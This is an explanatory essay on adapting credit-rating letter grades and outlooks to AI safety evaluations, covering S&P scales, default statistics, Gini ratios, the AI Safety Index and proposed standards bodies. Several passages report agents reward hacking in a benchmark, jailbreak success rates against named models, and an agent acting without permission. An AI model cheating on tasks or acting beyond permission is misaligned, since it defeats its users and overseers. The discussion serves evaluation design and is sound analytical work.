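# Letter grades and outlooks for AI safety evaluations: what they convey and what they leave out

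## Bond ratings, AI safety evaluations and the proposal to join them

A credit rating is a short code, such as AAA or BB+, that gives a rating agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts on time. Investors have relied on such codes for more than a century. Agencies usually add an outlook, a one-word label for the direction the rating may move next. AI models have no settled equivalent. Developers, outside researchers and governments test them for dangerous abilities and harmful conduct, and report the results as percentages, tables and long documents. In 2025 and 2026, several people proposed condensing those results into something closer to a bond rating, or setting up a body that could do so.

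### Bonds and the scale from AAA to D

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. An investor might lend a company $1,000 today, and the company promises to pay $50 in interest every year for ten years and repay the $1,000 at the end. If the company breaks that promise, it defaults, and the investor may recover part of the money or none of it. Few investors can study every borrower's accounts, so John Moody began rating railroad bonds for them in 1909. IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings* (2026) retells this history to argue that AI companies now need ratings too.

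The scale most people have in mind is Standard and Poor's, now S&P Global Ratings (2025), which defines its long-term debt ratings as follows.

| Grade | Borrower's position, in brief | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Extremely strong capacity to pay | Investment |
| AA | Very strong capacity | Investment |
| A | Strong, but somewhat more exposed to bad conditions | Investment |
| BBB | Adequate; bad conditions are more likely to weaken it | Investment |
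| BB | Faces major ongoing uncertainties | Speculative |
| B | Can pay now; bad conditions would probably impair that | Speculative |
| CCC | Vulnerable now; needs good conditions in order to pay | Speculative |
| CC | No default yet, but the agency regards one as virtually certain | Speculative |
| C | Highly vulnerable, and this debt ranks lower or would recover less | Speculative |
| D | In default | Default |

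The grades from AA down to CCC can take a plus or a minus sign, for a total of 22 grades on the full scale. Each step, such as from BBB to BBB-, is called a notch. The notch between BBB- and BB+ matters most because it separates investment grade from speculative grade, and many pension funds and insurers have rules limiting how much speculative debt they may hold. In September 2026, GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* relayed a Financial Times report that two banks advising Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying the rating agencies to give both companies investment grade once they list their shares. Those ratings would cover the companies' debts, not the safety of their models.

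S&P defines default precisely. A missed payment counts as a default unless S&P expects payment within the contract's grace period, up to 30 calendar days, or within five business days if the contract sets no grace period. A bankruptcy petition also counts, as does a restructuring that a distressed borrower imposes on its lenders. Outsiders can therefore check years later which borrowers defaulted and what grade each had beforehand.

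Every grade above D is an opinion. S&P Global Ratings describes its ratings as opinions, not statements of fact, and says it does not audit the information it receives. It gives issue ratings to particular debts and issuer ratings to borrowers as a whole. A borrower's junior bond can have a lower grade than its senior bond because it is repaid later in a bankruptcy.

A scale of this kind is ordinal, meaning that it orders the grades but doesn't measure the distances between them. The definitions put AA above A and A above BBB, but nothing in them makes those two gaps equal. Readers can therefore sort borrowers by letter, but averaging the letters requires first deciding how much each step is worth.

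### What an AI safety evaluation produces

AI models are the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer questions in text and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It uses a set of items, each of which is a question, a request or a small simulated job. Because a model's output is partly random, the same item can produce a refusal on one attempt and full instructions on the next, so careful evaluators give the model each item several times. Each attempt is called a run. A judge then marks every response against a written standard. The judge may be a person but is more often another AI model, because there are thousands of responses to read. A formula turns the marks into a score.

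A common score for harmful responses is the violation rate, the share of responses that the judge marks as breaking the standard. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper behind a benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons, uses this measure:

violation rate = 100 × (unsafe responses ÷ all responses)

The benchmark computes the violation rate over all responses and for each hazard category, then converts the results to named grades. If an evaluator gives a model 1,000 items five times each and the judge marks 150 of the 5,000 responses as unsafe, the violation rate is 3 percent.

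That figure includes the effects of the judge's mistakes. Suppose 150 of 5,000 responses broke the standard, and the judge misses one in ten of them and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the 4,850 acceptable ones. It will report about 184 violations (135 real and 49 false), and the published rate will be 3.7 percent instead of 3 percent. When violations are rare, false alarms among the many acceptable responses can change the rate more than missed violations do.

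Averaging also hides how results vary between scenarios. The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of model tests that includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which is cheating by an agent in order to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in November 2026, scored 8.0 percent. An agent would get that score if it cheated in 8 percent of runs in every scenario, or if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The difference would matter a good deal to a company whose work resembled one of those two scenarios. Only the full results, meaning the outcomes over all items, runs, hazards and test conditions before anyone summarises them, can distinguish the two agents.

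### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

People use "safety" for at least three different measurements, and a grade that does not specify which one it covers is close to meaningless.

Dangerous capability is what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it, such as breaking into a bank's network or guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. Evaluators try to find the most the model can do by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further, which is called elicitation. The score is usually the share of tasks the model completes, so a high score is a bad sign for safety, though it may appeal to a customer who wants the same skills for defence or medicine.

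Harmful behaviour is what the model actually does. Sometimes a user requests it, as when a chatbot supplies instructions for an attack. It can also occur when the user means no harm. Gray Swan's agents, for example, cheated even though their users had asked for ordinary work.

A capability's safeguards are the training that makes a model refuse and the filters that block what gets past the refusal. Evaluators measure their strength by attacking them. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals, succeeds 5.7 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers can try again, so a safeguard score means little without the number of attempts it covers. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, twenty attempts would break through about 69 percent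 of the time at the higher rate and 25 percent at the lower. The twenty-attempt figures are illustrations and not forecasts, because real attempts are not independent and some requests take far more attempts than others.

The three measurements can give conflicting indications of risk. A weak model that obeys every request has very poor safeguards but may still be harmless because it has no dangerous knowledge to share. A very capable model with excellent safeguards can show no problems in testing and become dangerous once someone finds a reliable jailbreak. Anyone who rates both models on one scale must judge how much good safeguards offset the risk from high capability, and test results cannot settle that.

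Bond raters also combine many facts about a borrower into one letter, but their job is easier because all those facts bear on one event, default. AI safety has no such single event, since a leaked recipe for a nerve agent, a software agent that cheats and a chatbot that encourages self-harm are different failures with different victims.

### Why buyers and officials want a grade

A hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions, or an official deciding whether a release should go ahead, has only days or weeks to decide. The safety documentation for one major model can run to hundreds of pages, and outside testing adds more. Gray Swan alone publishes 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that insurers struggle to cover frontier AI, the most capable current models, because they have no assessment of catastrophic risk from a trusted third party.

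Some summaries of AI safety evaluations already exist. On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines five evaluations into one number. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents the index as a way to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The index measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and one of the five evaluations tests whether refusals survive common attacks. Because the index measures behaviour and safeguards, a model could score very well and still have alarming capabilities behind its refusals.

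Letter grades for AI safety also exist, but they apply to companies rather than models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers from A+ to F. None of the nine companies did better than a C+, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Calculating such scores requires assigning a number to each letter, which assumes distances between grades that an ordinal scale does not define. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also assessed companies, scoring the written safety policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. Both resemble issuer ratings in credit markets. A buyer choosing between two models from the same developer needs a rating of each model, the equivalent of an issue rating.

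### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, made the plainest call for a rating, modeled on film classification. American studios once faced different prohibitions in every town, and they responded with a voluntary national rating system. The article argues that AI developers are heading for the same problem with state laws on chatbots. Under its proposal, developers could choose to submit their models to an independent evaluator and receive a public label, and state attorneys general would pursue anyone who misrepresented their label. The economic argument is that developers know far more about their models than customers do, and that simple labels, such as those for nutrition or energy use, narrow this gap.

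The suggested labels include "child-safe", "mental-health appropriate" and "financial-advisory". Unlike AAA and BB, these labels have no order, since a model fit for financial advice ranks neither above nor below one fit for children. They are closer to a list of permitted uses, which may well be more useful to many buyers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposed AI Assurance Levels, which are ordered. Auditors use "assurance" to mean how much confidence an examination can support, so a high level would describe how thorough the audit was and would not by itself mean that the company was safer.

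More political effort has gone into creating a standards body. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an American body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that polices brokerage firms, is funded by them, and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis wanted the body operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Rivals approved, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as saying that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing.

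Within days, news emerged that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg story, reported that it was unclear what assessments the regulator would make or who would pay for them. By August a draft executive order was circulating inside the administration, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled. On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to proceed without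 government oversight and launch by early 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is expected to set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and to certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

FINRA does not give brokers letter grades, and a body modeled on it could test AI models for years without publishing a grade. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, proposes that such a body release unclassified ratings to the public, confidential findings to the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities to the government. Most people would see only the rating and could not look up the full results behind it.

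The same article gives two warnings about copying the credit agencies. The first is that bond issuers usually pay for their own ratings, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues see the closest parallel in AI developers who fund their own evaluators. The second is that test results "carry unreported uncertainty" and that a certificate issued on one date does not hold for a system that keeps changing. They want the body to state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported similar doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were giving outside evaluators more work.

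Better funding rules might deal with the conflict of interest, but they would leave two questions about the symbols themselves. The first is whether a letter and an outlook can convey uncertainty about a model's capabilities, including the possibility that testers missed some of them. The second is what information is lost when every result in a range, or tier, receives the same grade. If every violation rate between 1 and 3 percent earns a B, a buyer who sees only the B cannot tell 1.1 percent from 2.9.

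## What a letter grade asserts: an order, not a probability

How much a letter grade could convey about an AI model depends on what it means for a bond. In a guide to its rating definitions, S&P Global Ratings (2009) explained that its letters, which run from AAA to D, mainly rank borrowers against one another and are "not measures of absolute default probability". An A borrower should default less often than a BBB borrower, other things being equal, but S&P attaches no percentage to either letter.

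### What the agency puts into the letter

Likelihood of default counts most in S&P's ranking. S&P also weighs which lenders are repaid first in a bankruptcy, how much lenders would recover, and whether a given kind of borrower tends to decline slowly or collapse without warning. It has no formula for combining these factors.

S&P leaves out a percentage because defaults rise in recessions and fall in booms, and it does not say how likely any particular recession is. Instead, it links each letter from AAA to B to a hypothetical downturn that borrowers with that letter ought to survive. For AAA the benchmark is the Great Depression, when American output fell by 26.5 percent and unemployment reached almost 25 percent. A BBB borrower should get through a 3 percent fall in output, with unemployment at 10 percent and share prices down by half. For B the scenario is little more than a flat economy.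 The scenarios are not part of the definitions, and S&P doesn't guarantee that borrowers will survive them. Besides the letter's place in the order, they give it only a conditional meaning, which is that the borrower should still pay if a recession of the given size comes.

Rating agencies have said for years that a grade does not predict a specific default rate. A rating agency's article in The Treasurer (2008) noted that BBB structured finance securities, which bundle many loans together, had defaulted at an average of 0.18 percent a year between 1987 and 2007, but denied that BBB was therefore a prediction of 0.18 percent. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) makes the same point, explaining that nobody can foresee all the events that matter. The point about forecasting is fair, but the disclaimer is also convenient. An agency that never gives a percentage can't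 be wrong about one, although it can still get the order wrong.

### Forty-four years of defaults

In its annual study of corporate defaults, S&P Global Ratings (2025) counted how many borrowers with each letter grade at the start of a year defaulted before the year ended, for every year since 1981.

| Grade | Average yearly default rate, 1981–2024 (%) | Lowest year (%) | Highest year (%) | 2024 (%) |
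|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AA | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 (2008) | 0.00 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.38 (2008) | 0.00 |
| BBB | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.99 (2002) | 0.05 |
| BB | 0.56 | 0.00 | 4.24 (1982) | 0.17 |
| B | 2.93 | 0.25 (2007) | 13.84 (1991) | 1.72 |
| CCC/C | 26.12 | 0.00 (1981) | 49.46 (2009) | 28.36 |

The average default rates fall in exactly the order of the letter grades, but the rate within a grade can change greatly from year to year. Among B borrowers, 0.25 percent defaulted in 2007 and 10.87 percent in 2009, a more than fortyfold increase. An investor who took B to mean the average, a 2.93 percent chance of default, would have overestimated the risk about twelvefold in 2007 and underestimated it almost fourfold in 2009. S&P's guide calls this way of reading the averages a misuse.

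Comparing different letters across different years can also mislead, because a B in a bad year can be as risky as a CCC in a good one. B borrowers defaulted at a rate of 13.84 percent in 1991. The rate for CCC/C borrowers was lower in 2021, at 10.96 percent, and in 2022 it matched the 1991 B rate to two decimal places.

Within a single year, the order usually holds. In 37 of the 44 years, no letter had a higher default rate than the letter below it. The exceptions came from very small numbers. In 1981, two companies defaulted, both from the B group, so CCC/C borrowers looked safer than B borrowers. In 1982, 4.24 percent of BB borrowers defaulted, compared with 3.18 percent of B borrowers. The other five exceptions each depended on one or two defaults among investment-grade companies.

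Defaults fell by a further 19 percent in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*, so the default risk for at least some letter grades has probably changed again, even though their definitions have not. KBRA (2026), a smaller agency, found that among its own ratings from 2011 to 2025, borrowers rated below investment grade defaulted over ten years at nearly 18 times the rate of investment-grade borrowers.

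### Measuring the order with the Gini ratio

S&P summarizes how well its letter grades have sorted borrowers with one figure, the Gini ratio. To compute it, an analyst ranks all the borrowers from the worst grade to the best and keeps a running count of the year's defaulters along the ranking. If the grades were worthless, the first 10 percent of borrowers would include about 10 percent of the defaulters, and a graph of the running count would be a straight diagonal. Useful grades put the defaulters near the front, so the curve climbs steeply and then flattens.

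Gini ratio = area between the actual curve and the diagonal ÷ area between the ideal curve and the diagonal

A ratio of 0 means that the letters rank borrowers no better than chance. A ratio of 1, or 100 percent, means that every defaulter was rated lower than every survivor.

Suppose an agency grades 1,000 borrowers, putting 100 in the bottom grade, 300 in the middle and 600 in the top. Twenty default: 14 from the bottom grade, 5 from the middle and 1 from the top. Counting from the bottom grade up, the first 10 percent of borrowers include 70 percent of the defaulters, and the first 40 percent include 95 percent. When the share of defaulters is plotted against the share of borrowers counted, the area between the curve and the diagonal is 0.3675. If the 20 defaulters had been the first 20 borrowers counted, the area would have been 0.49, so the Gini ratio is 0.3675 ÷ 0.49, or 0.75.

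Suppose a recession doubles the number of defaulters in each grade, to 28, 10 and 2. Each grade is now twice as risky, but the Gini ratio rises only from 0.75 to 0.77 because each grade still accounts for the same share of defaulters. A high ratio is good evidence that the grades rank borrowers correctly by risk, but almost no evidence of how many will default.

For 2024, S&P reported a global ratio of 89.4 percent, against a long-run weighted average of 82.9 percent. Of the 130 defaulters rated at the start of that year, 97 came from the CCC/C group, which held only about one borrower in twenty by the study's figures. That is impressive sorting, though some of it was easy because CCC is for companies already in visible trouble. Sorting is harder over longer periods, and the average ratio drops to 75.1 percent over three years and 69.2 percent over seven. The ratio also varies by place. S&P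 put the American ratio for 2024 at 86.2 percent, and in its study of poorer countries it reported 76.8 percent for emerging markets.

Calibration is a separate test. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Bond grades don't come with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration in this strict sense. S&P makes a looser check, comparing each grade's default rate with the rate in past periods of similar economic conditions, and treats the result as secondary. It also intends a grade to mean roughly the same thing for every kind of debt, but its record on this is poor. S&P Global reports a five-year default rate of 0.34 percent for AAA companies and about ten times that, 3.49 percent, for AAA structured finance, the class that includes the mortgage securities of the 2008 crisis.

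### Why the record matters, and what AI has instead

An investor who knows these limits can still make good use of a B. Roughly 3 in 100 such borrowers default in an average year, and more than 10 in 100 have done so in the worst ones. Those numbers come from the record and not from the letter, which gives sceptics of AI grades a serious argument:

1. A letter alone gives a place in an order.
2. Readers learn how much risk goes with a letter from what later happened to the borrowers that held it.
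3. Such a record needs an event that outsiders can recognise, enough events to count, and new cases that resemble the old ones.
4. AI has no agreed event, few severe cases, and models that developers replace within months.
5. Readers of an AI safety letter would therefore learn the grader's order and nothing about the size of the risk.

The default table supports the first two steps. The average default rate rises by 2.4 percentage points from BB to B and by 23 points from B to CCC/C, which nobody could work out from the letters alone. Most of the dispute is about whether AI's position is as bad as the fourth step implies.

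The sceptics are right that severe harm is rare, which makes a ranking hard to test. Suppose a grader covers 50 models a year for ten years and gives half of them an A and half a B. Suppose also that severe incidents occur in 1 in 1,000 A models and 3 in 1,000 B models each year, a threefold gap, which is about the same as that between A and BBB bonds. Over the decade, the expected number of incidents is 0.25 among the A models and 0.75 among the B models. There is a 37 percent chance of no incidents, and only about a 45 percent chance that the B models have more incidents than the A models. After ten years, a good ranking would therefore be hard to tell from guesswork. S&P had far more cases to work with, with 1,349 borrowers in the first year of its count and several thousand by 2024.

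Lesser harms are common enough to count. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI developers, lists wrongful-death suits against several companies, sexualised images of minors made with xAI's Grok, and an Alibaba agent that acted without permission. A record of such cases could build up quickly, but it would be little evidence of whether a model is likely to help someone cause a catastrophe.

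An AI grader could build a track record for each letter grade even though models are replaced quickly, by pooling successive models, if the new ones resembled the old. S&P's figures for B already pool a changing population of companies. A single model on sale for a year can never have a five-year default rate, and even a published assessment ages fast. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the Future of Life Institute had chosen which companies to grade in its latest index.

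The record of B-rated AI models in one year would often be a poor guide to B-rated models the next, because what the models can do changes quickly. If a developer's 2025 and 2026 models both give way to 3 percent of attempts to get round their refusals, both might earn a B, but an attacker who breaks the newer one can do far more with it. In the first half of 2026, by the institute's account, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them. Past defaults are a better guide for credit ratings, because a heavily indebted retailer still fails in much the same way as it did in 1994.

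AI safety grades also lack a counterpart to default, though the contrast with bonds is easy to exaggerate. Distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company swaps its debt for something worth less, made up 59.3 percent of defaults in 2024. S&P counts an exchange as a default only if it judges that the company was in distress and that investors got materially less than the original promise. So the agency used its own judgement to identify most of that year's defaults, including defaults by companies it had graded itself. But bonds do have a written rule that everyone knows beforehand. AI developers and evaluators could write one too, but they would have to agree on how to decide who was responsible for an incident. For example, families who sue over a suicide allege that a chatbot encouraged it, and the company may blame other causes. The Future of Life Institute concedes that many such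 harms are "difficult to quantify, attribute, or compare consistently across companies".

### Incidents and attacks as outcomes

The best answer to the sceptics is to pick a more frequent event. Evaluators already practise red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and they could turn it into an outcome with a fixed definition. A model might count as having "defaulted" if, within 90 days of release, an outsider gets its full help with any request on a fixed list of prohibited ones. Default rates of 10 percent for A models and 60 percent for C models would mean about 2 or 3 defaults among 25 A models and 15 among 25 C models. The order would be clear within a year, and buyers would have a percentage for each letter.

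This would work best for grades of safeguards, since the event is what safeguards are meant to prevent. The grader would still have to control for how hard people try to break the model. A popular model attracts more attackers than an obscure one and may fail sooner for that reason alone, whereas a bond defaults whether or not anyone is trying to make it default. Incident counts have a similar weakness, because a chatbot with a hundred times as many users will produce more complaints even if it is equally safe. A fair comparison needs a common unit, such as failures per thousand hours of expert attack or incidents per million conversations, but the developer usually holds the usage figures needed to calculate the incident rate.

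If grades based on one set of attacks predict the results of another set, they measure something stable, but a broken safeguard is not yet a harm. Whether it leads to a poisoning or only to embarrassment depends on the model's capabilities and on who broke it. Incidents used to set grades also can't serve as an independent check on them. In its latest edition, the Future of Life Institute sensibly added companies' records of major safety incidents to the evidence behind its grades, so only later incidents can be used to check those grades independently.

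An AI grader could adapt S&P's use of hypothetical recessions and define each letter by the attack that a model withstands. A B might mean that the model withstands amateurs using published tricks, and an A that it withstands a week's work by a paid expert team. This needs no record of disasters, so readers would know what an A meant on the day it was released. Nobody would know how likely such an attack was, but S&P's letters don't give the likelihood of its recessions either. This seems a better basis for AI letters than waiting for enough catastrophes to compute an average, though the grader would have to keep making the attacks harder as attackers improved.

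### Arithmetic on letters: the AI Safety Index

A grader with no record of outcomes can still rank honestly. The Future of Life Institute goes further in its AI Safety Index and averages the ranks.

The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came mostly from public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave the companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. They graded against absolute standards, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade averages, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain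 scores. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
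| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The index grades companies rather than models, so its indicators include whistleblower protection, lobbying on AI laws and whether the company has signed various voluntary codes. Four of the nine indicators for current harms use results from safety benchmarks, which concern particular models.

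The published letters fit a rule in which each number on the scale is the minimum score for its letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 below the minimum for a B- and 0.36 above the minimum for a C+, so rounding to the nearest letter would have given it a B-. The much-repeated finding that no company beat a C+ therefore depends on using minimums rather than rounding. Under this rule, a drop of 0.03 was enough to lower OpenAI's grade. The company had 2.31 and a C+ in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Seven months later it had 2.28 and a C, which is the grade in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index itself gives that score a C in its table and a C+ in the accompanying text.

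Rounding matters less than the averaging that comes before it. Because the letters are only ordinal, any set of numbers that keeps their order represents them equally well. If a conclusion changes when a different set is used, it came from the numbers and not from the grades. Sorting companies by letter or counting how many reviewers gave a B or better produces the same result with any such set, but averaging may not.

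A company that gets an A from one reviewer and an F from another averages (4.0 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2.0, a C, and so does a company that gets two Cs. The first company's reviewers disagree about whether it is excellent or a failure, while the second's agree that it is mediocre. That disagreement is probably the most important thing a reader could know about the first company. Because the individual grades are confidential, nobody outside can tell which pair of grades produced a given C.

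Averages can also put companies in an order that the letters don't support. Suppose company X has an A and a D, and company Y has a B- and a C.

| Numbers for the letters | X: A and D | Y: B- and C | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| University scale (A = 4.0, A- = 3.7) | (4.0 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 2.50 | (2.7 + 2.0) ÷ 2 = 2.35 | X |
| Top letters closer together (A = 3.4, A- = 3.35) | (3.4 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 2.20 | (2.7 + 2.0) ÷ 2 = 2.35 | Y |

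The alternative numbers leave A+ at 4.3 and B+ at 3.3, so the letters stay in the same order, but the winner changes. X wins only if the distance from B- up to A is greater than the distance from D up to C. Those distances are 1.3 and 1.0 on the university scale, and 0.7 and 1.0 on the alternative scale. Whether excellence in one respect makes up for a poor result in another is a question about AI safety, but here the answer comes from a convention for university transcripts. On the university scale, the drop from D- to F is 0.7, about twice the size of any other notch, but it would still be far too small if safety grades resembled bond grades.

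Averaging the index's letter grades is harmless if the reviewers use the letters as numbers, with a B meaning 3.0. That is plausible for coursework, and most of the reviewers are academics who know the university scale well. It's harder to believe that all seven share a sense of how much worse an F in existential safety is than a D, since the institute let them weigh the indicators as they saw fit.

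The top of the ranking doesn't depend on this assumption, at least if we take the domain grades as given. Anthropic's letter is as high as OpenAI's or higher in all six domains, and the same is true of OpenAI against Google DeepMind and Google DeepMind against Meta. No set of numbers that keeps the letters in order could therefore reverse the first four places. Lower down, Alibaba Cloud matches Z.ai in five domains and has a higher grade in governance (D- against F), yet Z.ai ranks higher, by 0.88 to 0.87. Z.ai's lead comes from fractions of a grade that the domain letters don't show, and a gap of 0.01 between averages of letters is too small to mean anything.

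## What an outlook asserts: the chance that the grade will change

S&P Global Ratings' *Use Of CreditWatch And Outlooks* (2009) sets out the agency's rules for outlooks and for CreditWatch, its name for a review. It states how likely a BBB grade with a negative outlook is to change, although S&P won't say how likely a BBB borrower is to default. Both labels concern changes to the letter grade. A negative outlook means that S&P may lower the grade, so a borrower with a very high grade can have a negative outlook without being anywhere near default.

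### One in three, and one in two

S&P bases a letter grade on what it thinks is most likely to happen to the borrower. The outlook indicates how the grade might change if something else happens.

| | Positive or negative outlook | CreditWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chance of a rating action | One in three | One in two |
| Period | Generally up to two years for investment grade, one year for speculative grade | 90 days |
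| Usual reason | A trend or risk with uncertain effects | A particular event, such as a merger, or a sudden change in performance |

The period is shorter for speculative-grade borrowers because the finances of weaker borrowers change faster. A borrower on CreditWatch has no outlook until the review ends. Neither label limits the size of the change, which can be several notches. S&P can also change a grade without using either label first.

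An outlook is "stable" if the chance of a rating change is below one in three. A borrower with a 30 percent chance of a downgrade can therefore have the same outlook as one with a 2 percent chance. "Stable" describes the rating rather than the borrower's business, so a company with fast-growing profits gets a stable outlook if S&P doubts that the growth will last. The outlook entry in S&P Global Ratings' December 2025 definitions keeps the two periods but leaves out the fractions. It describes a stable rating only as "not likely to change", which few readers would take to allow a nearly one-in-three chance of change.

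S&P has a fourth label, "developing", for a grade that could go either way. Its example for CreditWatch is a company in merger talks with several suitors, and its example for an outlook is a subsidiary that the parent company plans to sell. The grade might rise if the buyer is strong and fall if the buyer is weak. The doubt is about an event still to come, though it is easy to mistake for doubt about what the grade should be today. Developing outlooks are also rare. They made up less than 0.4 percent of the outlooks Moody's assigned between 1995 and 2005, according to Hamilton's (2006) doctoral dissertation, *The Information Value of Credit Rating Outlooks*.

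### Why agencies hold the letter steady

Outlooks are useful because agencies don't change the letter whenever they learn something new. As Altman and Rijken (2007) explain in *The Added Value of Rating Outlooks and Rating Reviews to Corporate Bond Ratings*, agencies rate "through the cycle", looking past ups and downs that they expect to be temporary. This keeps letters stable but makes them slower to reflect news and worse at predicting defaults. Outlooks and reviews partly make up for this by conveying the newer information.

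*The price impact of rating announcements* (Micu, Remolona and Wooldridge, 2006) found the same pattern in a small sample. Only 10 percent of 30 downgrades picked at random from 2001 to 2004 referred to new developments, while 60 percent of 30 negative reviews referred to a recent announcement by the company. The paper gives the insurance broker Aon as a typical case. S&P gave Aon a negative outlook in August 2003 after disappointing profits. In October 2004, when regulators announced an investigation, S&P downgraded Aon and put it on review for a second downgrade. Aon settled with the regulators in March 2005, and S&P left the grade unchanged.

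Stable letters are useful because people act on them, and undoing those actions is expensive. Some fund managers must sell a bond that falls to speculative grade, and buying it back a month later costs money again. Moody's *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (2006) compared the agency's letters with grades derived largely from share prices. The share-price grades changed 18 times for every change in Moody's letters. They predicted defaults over one year somewhat better, with an accuracy ratio (another name for the Gini ratio) of 84.6 percent, compared with slightly more than 80 percent for Moody's letters. But only 13.7 percent of borrowers kept the same share-price grade for a year, while about 78 percent kept the same Moody's letter. In 2002 Moody's considered dropping outlooks as part of a plan to make its ratings more timely. It kept outlooks after more than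 35 meetings with investors, borrowers and regulators, who wanted stable letters.

AI graders would face a similar choice. Suppose a hospital's rules forbid using any model graded below B. On Monday someone publishes a jailbreak that would lower the hospital's model to a C, and on Friday the developer blocks it. If graders changed the grade after every such event, the hospital would have to switch models and then switch back. If they kept the B and marked it as under review, the hospital could avoid switching, but the grade would be too high until Friday, and the hospital would know this only if it noticed the review.

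### How well the labels predict

Hamilton studied 7,431 bond issuers that Moody's rated between January 1995 and September 2005. He listed the issuers at the start of each month, with their grades and outlooks, and recorded what happened to them afterwards. Each issuer on each list counts as one observation, for a total of 266,200. This total overstates the amount of independent evidence, because an issuer that stayed on the lists for five years contributes 60 nearly identical observations.

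Moody's downgraded the borrower at the end of 60.9 percent of its reviews for downgrade. Of the borrowers under such a review on the date of a monthly list, it downgraded 73 percent within a year. The first figure counts each review once and covers only how it ended. The second is higher partly because it follows borrowers for twelve months, while the average review lasts about three, so it includes downgrades that came after a review had ended without one. The monthly lists also count a six-month review about six times and a one-month review about once, which would raise the second figure further if long reviews end in a downgrade more often than short ones. The 73 percent figure is the relevant one for an investor who sees the label today and plans to hold the bond for a year.

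Moody's *CLO Methodology RFC and Current CLO Landscape* (2020) has newer figures on how each outlook or review ended, covering January 2000 to July 2020.

| Label | Downgrade (%) | No change (%) | Upgrade (%) | Average move in notches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review for downgrade | 60 | 39 | 1 | -0.9 |
| Negative outlook | 46 | 50 | 4 | -0.6 |
| Stable outlook | 19 | 69 | 12 | -0.1 |
| Positive outlook | 1 | 51 | 47 | +0.5 |
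| Review for upgrade | 1 | 21 | 78 | +1.1 |

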